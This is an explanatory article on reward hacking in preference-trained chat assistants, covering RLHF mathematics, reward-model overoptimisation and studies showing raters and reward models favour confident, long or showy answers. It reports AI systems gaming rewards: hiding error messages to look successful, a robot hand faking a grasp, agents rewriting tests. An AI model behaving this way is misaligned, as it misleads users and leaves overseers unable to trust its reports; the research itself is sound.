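# Reward hacking in preference-trained assistants: looking helpful or expert instead of being right

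## How human ratings become a training signal, and how that signal can reward looking right

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model that predicts text. Its developers then train it further on judgements of its answers by paid raters, users, or other models that imitate human judgement. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model to predict these judgements, then trains the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Reward hacking means raising that score without improving what the developer wanted to improve, or while making it worse. When an assistant answers questions, the developer mostly wants correct answers, but surface features such as length, a confident tone, technical vocabulary or agreement with the user can earn a high score even when the answer is wrong.

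Suppose a user has tested positive for an illness that affects one person in a thousand, and asks how likely they are to have it. The test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. One answer explains in two sentences that the chance is about 2 per cent, because among 1,000 people one is ill and about 50 healthy people also test positive. The other has a heading, a bulleted explanation of sensitivity and specificity, a conclusion in bold type that the chance is 95 per cent, and sensible advice about seeing a doctor. The rater has a long queue of such pairs and perhaps two minutes for this one, so she does not work out the sum. Ninety-five per cent sounds about right to her for a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, and the longer answer looks like the work of somebody who knows statistics, so she marks it as better. The training data now contain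 one comparison that favours headings, terminology and the wrong number.

### From comparisons to a score

One such vote changes little, but the training pipeline gathers many thousands and fits a scoring function to them. The standard published example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test. They first wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This produced the base policy, which is the model before anyone optimises it for ratings. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the set of probabilities a model gives to its possible answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded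 6 to 36 comparisons.

The contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for such a complex task, and it probably is. But agreement is a weak check on correctness, because two raters who find the same wrong answer plausible will also agree. For the training data, OpenAI asked the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when the criteria conflicted. It asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

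To turn comparisons into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function σ turns any score difference into the probability that the rater picks A. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 0.8 for A gives 69 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. The score difference is the logarithm of the odds that the rater picks A.

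The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the score. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). For the medical question, this raises the score of the 95 per cent answer relative to the 2 per cent answer. The data record which answer the rater chose, but not why. If answers with headings and terminology win often enough, a reward model can predict the raters' choices quite well from those features, which is much easier than checking the arithmetic. In a cross-validation test, OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training set 72 per cent of the time and those of other contractors 70 per cent of the time, close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other.

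### Raising the score

In the last stage the assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Without some restraint, this can carry the assistant towards text unlike anything the raters compared, where the reward model's scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the base policy, and maximise

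mean reward − w × KL

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the base policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The weight w sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the base policy, so a smaller w permits more optimisation pressure.

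A developer can also apply a reward model without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the base policy produces N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Selection gets stronger as N increases. For large sets of distinct answers, the KL divergence from the base policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 0.6 for N = 4 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

This does not mean that RLHF makes assistants less accurate in general. In the InstructGPT evaluation, the optimised models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, they made up information 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. Raters tend to prefer right answers when they can recognise them, so the problem arises on questions where they cannot.

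### Correctness, approval and the training reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correctness, human approval and the training reward. Correctness is what the developer actually wants, but establishing it typically takes one or more experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. Human approval is one person's judgment, usually made in a hurry. The training reward is an automatic substitute for human approval, typically a reward model, because developers can't afford to pay a person to judge every answer the algorithm tries. Correctness is therefore the true reward and the training reward is the proxy reward, with human approval in between.

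If raters fall for rhetoric, a reward model that imitates them will score rhetoric highly, and optimisation will make rhetoric more common. People can catch a reward model's errors when they don't share its weakness. For example, an algorithm may find barely readable text that an automatic metric happens to score highly, but any person who reads it will reject it. Wen and colleagues consider this case less harmful for that reason. If the weakness came from the raters, human approval may rise with the training reward while correctness stays the same. Wen and colleagues tested this possibility with evaluators under a time limit. A developer who looks only at approval ratings would think such a training run had succeeded.

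The problem remains when an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers) replaces the human raters. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that the training reward then inherits the judge's blind spots and stylistic biases.

The same survey sorts reward hacking by what the model exploits. At one end, a model exploits surface features that correlate with high scores, through verbosity, formatting, politeness or sycophancy (endorsing the user's view even where it is wrong). At the other, a coding agent rewrites the tests that should check its program, or tampers with a log. Tampering is easier to identify, because an edited test file leaves a trace and hardly anyone would defend the edit, whereas a heading or a confident tone may be entirely proper in a good answer. In the medical example, the comparison ran as the developer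 designed it, without tampering, and the wrong answer won because of what a rater could establish in two minutes.

### Which traits become more common

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a more exact account of optimisation than saying it "exploits" whatever the reward model gets wrong. The paper derives its result while studying agreement with false beliefs, but the result holds for any trait of an answer.

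They start from the objective above, mean reward minus a KL penalty, and suppose that training reaches its exact optimum. The best policy then has a known form. For each prompt,

new share of an answer = base share × exp(β × reward) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the base policy's answers and serves only to make the shares add up to one. So the optimised policy is the base policy with every answer reweighted according to its score. Here β measures optimisation pressure. Readers who go to the literature should take care with this letter, since many papers, including the one on InstructGPT, use β for the weight on the KL penalty. The two are reciprocals, and a large β means strong optimisation in one convention and weak optimisation in the other.

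Now pick a trait and let g equal 1 for answers that have it and 0 for answers that do not. Under the new policy, the share of answers with the trait is the base average of g × exp(β × reward), divided by Z. Subtract the base share and what remains is a covariance:

change in the trait's share = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z

Since Z is positive, a trait becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the weight exp(β × reward) across answers sampled from the base policy. This holds whether the trait is good or bad, and whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

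For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the formula can also take this form:

change in the trait's share = p(1 − p) × (m1 − m0) / Z

Here p is the trait's share under the base policy, m1 is the average weight among answers with the trait, and m0 is the average weight among answers without it. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base policy almost always or almost never shows the trait. If a model already gets a question right in nearly every draw, its share of right answers will therefore change little in either direction unless the rewards are extreme. Because the weights are exponential, a few answers with very high scores can dominate m1 when β is large, even if the typical answer with the trait scores no better than one without it.

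Under weak optimisation, the condition is simpler. For small β, the change is approximately β × Cov(g, reward), so whether the trait spreads depends only on whether answers that have it score higher on average than answers that lack it. For best-of-N, the change is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of base-policy answers that score no higher than the given answer. This change depends on how the answers rank, regardless of how far apart their scores are.

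In each version, optimisation amplifies a bias that is already in the reward. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the raters' comparisons. Only comparisons between an answer with the trait and one without it can create a gap in mean reward between the two groups. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, that gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose the answer with the trait in these mixed pairs. This average can be negative even when most raters prefer the showy answer in most pairs. If raters choose each of nine showy answers over a plain one 60 per cent of the time, but choose a tenth, which contains an obvious blunder, only 1 per cent of the time, the average log-odds are about −0.09, and the reward slightly favours plain answers on average. A few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences, so it matters whether raters catch the blunders.

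The derivation assumes unlimited comparison data for learning the reward and exact optimisation afterwards. Real training only approximates both. Shapira and colleagues did check the predicted direction for one trait, agreement with the user, and they also worked out a penalty to correct for that trait.

### A worked example

Four kinds of answer are enough to show the mechanism, since an answer can be right or wrong and showy or plain. Suppose the base policy is right half the time, the reward model gives 0.2 for being right and 1 for being showy, and β = 2.

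| Kind of answer | Base share | Reward | Weight exp(2 × reward) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and plain | 40% | 0.2 | 1.49 | 17.2% |
| Right and showy | 10% | 1.2 | 11.02 | 31.7% |
| Wrong and plain | 30% | 0 | 1.00 | 8.6% |
| Wrong and showy | 20% | 1.0 | 7.39 | 42.5% |

Each new share is the base share multiplied by its weight and divided by the total, Z = 3.48. The share of showy answers rises from 30 to 74 per cent. Mean reward rises from 0.40 to 0.84, so the training run would look successful on a chart of reward, but accuracy falls from 50 to 49 per cent.

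The reward model in this example rewards correctness. Accuracy improves within each style, from 33 to 43 per cent among showy answers and from 57 to 67 per cent among plain ones. Overall accuracy still falls, because optimisation makes so many more answers showy, and showy answers were mostly wrong to begin with. A developer who compared accuracy only within each style would see an improvement, even though users get fewer correct answers overall.

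Right and wrong answers also have the same mean reward under the base policy, 0.4, so the small-β rule predicts no first-order change in accuracy. At β = 2, however, the average exponential weight is 3.56 for wrong answers and 3.40 for right ones, which lowers accuracy by about one percentage point.

The loss is only one point, and in this example more pressure would reverse it. At β = 5, accuracy is 58 per cent, because the answers with the highest reward are both right and showy, and they eventually crowd out the rest. If the system instead used best-of-N, drawing four answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, 76 per cent of the results would be showy and 58 per cent would be right. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so the small bonus for being right decides between answers in the same style. Showy answers become much more common under either method. The effect on accuracy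 depends on how the base policy mixes the two traits, how large the rewards are, and whether the model can produce an answer that is both right and showy, which it may not be able to do on a hard question.

### The robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball

This failure predates chat assistants. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the method that RLHF for language models later used. A person compares short segments of an agent's behaviour, an algorithm fits a reward function to the person's choices, and the agent trains on that reward. The method was attractive because people can often recognise behaviour they could not specify in code. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

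OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball. Instead, it moved between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be grasping it. Evaluators approved because the flat picture gave them few clues to depth. The learned reward could match their choices perfectly and still be wrong, because the choices themselves were mistaken. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, without changing the learning algorithm.

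Wang and colleagues put camera-angle tricks in the same category as rewriting tests, because both act on the means people use to observe the work. The robot hand seems a borderline case, because it ended up where it looked successful from the camera's position, without altering the camera or the score. This is similar to an answer with an error in a step that the rater has no time to check.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about this kind of case. In its model, the evaluator sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares outcomes according to that belief. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages, so a user who sees no error doesn't know whether the installation failed. If the user takes the lack of an error as a sign of success, a failure with a hidden message gets a better rating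 than the same failure with a visible one.

Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF then selects the policy that looks best to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues proved that, where each situation always produces the same observation, any such policy that falls short of the truly best one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means leading the evaluator to overestimate the policy's results more than the best policy would. Overjustification means giving up real value to make a good impression, as in their example of an assistant that clutters its output with needlessly detailed logs. The evaluator in this model lacks some information but otherwise compares options sensibly, so the failure does not depend on carelessness.

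### How far a reward model can be pushed

Better visibility would have helped the robot's evaluators, but even when the labels are sound, a reward model can learn them imperfectly. The usual reference for this problem is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a model produces two common answers, each 49 per cent of the time, and one rare answer, 2 per cent of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively. The reward tracks quality for the two common answers, which make up 98 per cent of the output, so a spot check would suggest that it works. But the rare answer, which is the worst of the three, gets the highest reward. Applying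 the exponential reweighting to these numbers raises mean acceptability from 0.74 to about 0.86 near β = 30, then lowers it towards 0.4 as β grows further.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked what the gold model thought such a policy was worth. The gold score rose at first and later declined, while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, two formulas fitted the gold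 score:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is unrelated to the optimisation pressure in the earlier formulas. The coefficient α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks. For best-of-N, the curve is a parabola in which the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions held up when they then extended the experiment to N = 60,000.

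Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different faults. One is noise. If the proxy equals the true reward plus an independent error, choosing answers by proxy score partly selects for lucky errors. When the true reward and the error have bell-shaped distributions with equal variance, only half of each apparent gain is real. This noise makes the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it cannot by itself make the true reward fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the pairs the reward model learned from, it will keep rewarding length well past the point where more words help.

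Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty, which is standard practice, worked like early stopping in this set-up and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the base policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They expected more from collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model during optimisation. By their formula, this reduces the loss from unfamiliar answers but not the loss from noise.

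The experiment covers only the gap between a reward model and its labels. It does not cover cases where raters choose an answer because it merely appears to be what they wanted. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, using the robot hand as their example. Any loss from that source would be in addition to what these curves show.

Later work has extended the curves to direct alignment methods, which many developers now use to train the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation still occurs with these methods. When they replaced the gold score with win rates judged by GPT-4, the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off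 between win rate and KL divergence but did not eliminate the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues also found no clean rule for how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They proved this for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, then tested how the gain depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation with clean labels and about 95 per cent with noisy ones, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy.

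If the rule is right, a developer should let the KL budget grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and more data of the same kind will bring slow improvement. In its simplest form, the rule implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences.

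## Confident tone and the errors that raters miss

Gao and colleagues' experiment used a gold model in place of human raters, so whatever the model preferred was right by definition. Real raters can be wrong, and if they keep overlooking the same kind of mistake, more of their comparisons will only teach the reward model to overlook it more reliably. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) was an early attempt to measure what raters overlook and whether a confident tone makes them overlook more.

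### What a single score leaves out

They listed ten faults that an answer can have whatever the task. These included refusing a reasonable request, repetition, factual error, and inconsistency, which here means misrepresenting the text supplied in the prompt. They collected 900 answers to prompts that asked for a news summary, a product description or a how-to guide. Four language models wrote most of the answers, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked each answer for the ten faults. A separate group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

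A regression then estimated how much each fault lowered the overall score. Refusal lowered it the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. The four rarest faults had no measurable effect. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalize refusals far more than false statements.

Effort probably explains part of this. On an agreement scale where 1 is perfect, the crowdworkers reached 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. Refusals are easy to see, but finding a factual error means looking something up. First impressions seem to matter too. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that belonged to a different prompt. The workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though a product description is just as true under the wrong prompt.

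### The same models, told to sound sure

In the second experiment, a hidden instruction told the model to respond cautiously, as if it hardly knew the topic, or authoritatively, as if it knew the topic well. Two other instructions asked for simple words or technical language. The experiment produced 1,500 answers, including those written with no extra instruction. Because an instruction might change how many errors an answer actually contains, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table excludes refusals.

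| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers underreported errors in every condition, but much more so for authoritative answers than for cautious ones. They reported more than half as many errors as the careful check found in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in authoritative answers. Although the authoritative answers contained about twice as many errors as the cautious ones, the crowdworkers reported fewer than a third as many in them. The pattern was the same for inconsistency. Technical language hardly changed the crowdworkers' estimates.

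The workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and their median pay was a little over £13 an hour. This suggests they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

The careful checks have limits. The people who did them also designed the experiment, and each of the five conditions had only about 60 of the 300 answers, so the difference between 12.5 and 24.6 per cent is roughly eight answers. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent is much harder to explain by these limits.

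More assertive answers also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This alone does not show that tone raised the scores, because good answers may sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues offered preliminary evidence about training by comparing Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning. At the same quality score, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. But the two models differ in size, data and much else, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. As Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is a reason to run a better experiment.

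### Measuring whether confidence is justified

A confident tone is a fault only if the assistant's accuracy does not support it. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions. It states 90 per cent confidence on 50 of them and gets 45 right, and it states 60 per cent confidence on the other 50 and gets 30 right. It is perfectly calibrated. After further training, it states 95 per cent confidence on every question but still gets 75 right, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 points.

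Researchers usually report the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. In the example, the error rises from 0 to 0.20. The user can also no longer tell the safer answers from the riskier ones. If the assistant had stated 75 per cent confidence in every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but the user still couldn't tell them apart.

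"Confidence" can mean the probability that a model assigns to the words of its answer, the figure it gives when asked, or the tone of its sentences. These can differ. In the philosophical essay *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that answers 50 questions with 70 per cent confidence and gets exactly 35 right, but begins every reply with "The answer is". The 70 per cent figure is perfectly calibrated, but a user who sees only the sentences gets no warning about the 15 wrong answers.

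Model explanations can mislead users as well as hurried crowdworkers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 301 participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was correct. Most lacked the expertise to check it. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants overestimated accuracy. The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. Longer ones raised participants' confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the wording reflected the model's internal probability, participants judged accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

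### What reward models do with a hedge

If raters respond to tone, reward models trained on their ratings should learn to do the same. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on answers to questions about capital cities, varying how the answers opened. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm 100% certain") 0.82, and hedged ones ("I'm not sure, maybe") −1.86.

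The human comparisons behind that reward model showed a similar but weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones, and emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts. These raters penalized doubt without favouring emphasis, so plain statements with neither hedges nor emphasis were the safest choice. Users also assume that plain statements are certain. In the accompanying user study, people relied on them nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

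To isolate the effect, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a confidence score of either 7 to 10 or 0 to 3, on a ten-point scale, to otherwise identical answers. The reward models consistently favoured the version with the higher score, even when raters had rejected the answer.

Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one leading a standard leaderboard at the time. In their ideal ranking, a direct right answer comes first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five models ranked direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

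Part of this bias is easy to remove. Fein and colleagues averaged the reward model's internal activations for hedged answers and for direct ones, took the difference as a direction, and removed that direction before computing the score. The penalty for hedging shrank in all five models, and average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1 per cent. They also tried a related correction for stated confidence levels. At full strength, it doubled the correlation between confidence and correctness in one model. It cut the correlation by more than half in the two models that were best calibrated to begin with, apparently because their preference for confidence had given some indication of which answers were correct.

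### What happens after preference training

The evidence on trained assistants is less consistent. Leng and colleagues compared models before and after preference training and found that the trained models' stated confidence clustered at the top of the scale. They also write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but in their results for Llama 3 8B, calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. A model that always claims near certainty becomes better calibrated when it is right more often. On school maths problems solved step by step, calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55 to 74 per cent.

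Their two remedies reduced the error further. One retrains the reward model to favour high stated confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The other removes the confidence figure before scoring, then rewards high confidence only when the answer scores better than a running average. With Llama 3 8B answering common-sense questions directly, the second method lowered the calibration error from 0.17 to 0.05 without reducing accuracy. However, both methods tie confidence to approval, so where raters approve of wrong answers, the model will learn to be confident about those too.

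The trend is clearer in the model's internal probabilities. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They asked each copy the same 22,267 trivia questions and counted the near-certain answers, those with an average probability per token (a word or part of a word) of at least 95 per cent. The last column is calculated from the other two.

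| Training stage | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Share of near-certain answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After imitating sample answers | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After training on comparisons | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After training on automatically checked answers | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Near-certain errors became almost fourteen times as common. Imitation training first multiplied them by four, and training on comparisons then more than doubled them, so preference data cannot be the whole cause. Near-certain right answers also became almost four times as common. Because the threshold is an average per token, a three-token answer can pass it with an overall probability of only 0.86. This makes the final 13 per cent less alarming than it looks, but it doesn't make the rise from 4 per cent any less alarming. The results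 for other model families need more caution because one of the paper's tables shows accuracy falling after training and another shows it rising.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes one proposed explanation, "preference collapse", in which the model concentrates its probability on the kind of answer people prefer and neglects alternatives that might be correct. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that blending a tuned model with its base model partly restores calibration while keeping accuracy high.

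### Why a program can reward guessing too

A program checked the answers for the last row of the Tülu table, so that row involves no human judgement of tone. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also found that training on automatically checked answers to mathematical problems made overconfident models more overconfident.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for confident errors that doesn't depend on raters being fooled. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so always guessing maximizes its expected score. For example, a model that can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and has a one in four chance on each of the rest, scores 60 with no errors if it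 abstains on the rest. If it guesses instead, it ranks higher with a score of about 70, but gives about 30 wrong answers.

In this case the program marks every answer correctly, but the scoring rule deducts nothing for wrong ones. A penalty would therefore help, but better raters would not. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right, p, is greater than k/(1 + k), which is 75 per cent for a penalty of three points. Kalai and colleagues want the developers of the main existing benchmarks to change their scoring. They think separate tests for false statements would achieve little while leaderboards still rewarded guesses.

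The guessing incentive explains less about tone. A grading program that looks for "Paris" gives the same mark to "Paris" and "I think it's Paris", so it discourages abstaining but not hedging, whereas raters who dislike doubt discourage both. Hedges were rare in the assistants of 2023. Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and only about 5 per cent of answers to ordinary prompts contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When prompts asked for such expressions, 47 per cent of the confident answers were wrong. Developers have since replaced all nine models, so these figures describe the period when Hosking and colleagues were working and are weak evidence about today's assistants.

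### Whether raters know what they preferred

Hosking and colleagues suggested using trained, well-paid raters and combining several judgements of each answer. It would also help if raters could notice and report what drives their choices, but Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gives some reason to doubt that they can. Fifty online raters compared pairs of answers and explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected, and they failed to notice 91 per cent of the time. One rater had chosen a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other answer, which contained factual errors, the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

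Psychologists call this choice blindness. The experiment undermines the practice of using raters' stated reasons to check their votes. The 91 per cent is not an error rate for training data, because the swap came after the choice and the original choice may have been good. The page also showed only one answer, with no label to compare.

Wu also tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model by reversing some at random. Reversing 16 per cent of the labels for a small model, or 33 per cent for a larger one, halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers. Accuracy, which developers are more likely to monitor, fell much more slowly, dropping by less than one point when 10 per cent of the labels were reversed. As the labels got worse, the scores also correlated more strongly with answer length. Reversing labels on close calls did far more damage than reversing them on clear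 cases, and raters are most likely to rely on tone when the call is close.

Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many raters, but mistakes caused by shared working conditions might not. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that long or distressing work may shift what raters reward. If many raters work under the same conditions, their votes could shift in the same direction, and the resulting agreement would look like a sign of quality. The paper includes a plan for testing this, but nobody has yet measured the effect.

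### When confidence is useful

Raters often have good reason to dislike hedging. Hedging on a correct answer wastes the user's time, so Fein and colleagues rank a direct, correct answer highest. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of hedging in a trivia game where players decided whether to rely on an AI agent or look the answer up. When the agent sounded confident on right answers and hedged on wrong ones, players made the correct decision 97 per cent of the time. When it hedged on some right answers, this fell to 66 per cent in the affected rounds, lower than the 76 per cent when it sounded sure of some wrong ones. But the harm from overconfidence lasted longer. Once the wording became reliable again, players who had seen hedged right answers recovered to 98 per cent, while those who had seen confident wrong answers reached only 86 per cent. Each version of the game had just 25 players,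 so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

Hedging can also be purely stylistic. Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2 for a sloe gin recipe. Under the cautious instruction, it expressed concern about encouraging illegal activity and recommended a licensed distiller. Under the authoritative instruction, it praised the drink and began listing ingredients. The model could produce a recipe in both cases, so its hedging came from the instruction and gave the user no information about the model's knowledge. Rewarding hedging on every answer would encourage more of this uninformative hedging.

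## Length, lists, jargon and vagueness in reward models

Length is easier to measure than tone, so it was the first surface feature for which researchers could estimate how much of the reward it explained. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with RLHF on three public sets of comparisons: WebGPT, in which people judged long answers to general questions; Stack, in which Stack Exchange users' votes decided between technical answers; and RLCD, which consists of synthetic dialogues. Training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

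To separate the effect of length from everything else, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. Suppose a reward model gives every 100-token answer 0 and every 200-token answer 1. An assistant that moves from 100 tokens to 200 gains one point, but the gain within each band is zero. In the experiments, the gain within bands made up 2 per cent of the total gain on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because the trained model wrote few answers as short as the old ones. A second run with a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the figure rose to 15 per cent.

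Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated raters preferred the result to the starting model 56 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD the figures were 64 and 63 per cent. The simulated raters were language models, which may also be biased towards longer answers. But when the researchers drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the win rates on the two datasets were only 48 and 52 per cent, even though these answers were longer than those from the length-trained model. Training for length under a KL penalty seems to have made the answers more descriptive as well as longer.

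Developers of reward models have since tried to remove the bias towards length, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models school maths problems with a right answer of about 170 words, the same answer padded to about 480, and a wrong answer of about 180. Padding should not affect how often a reward model prefers the right answer. The oldest model did no better than chance at choosing the right answer when it was short, and much better when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite fault and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long right one.

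### Changing one feature at a time

The effects of other features are hard to separate in ordinary answers, because a long answer often also has more headings, terminology and content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to isolate five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy.

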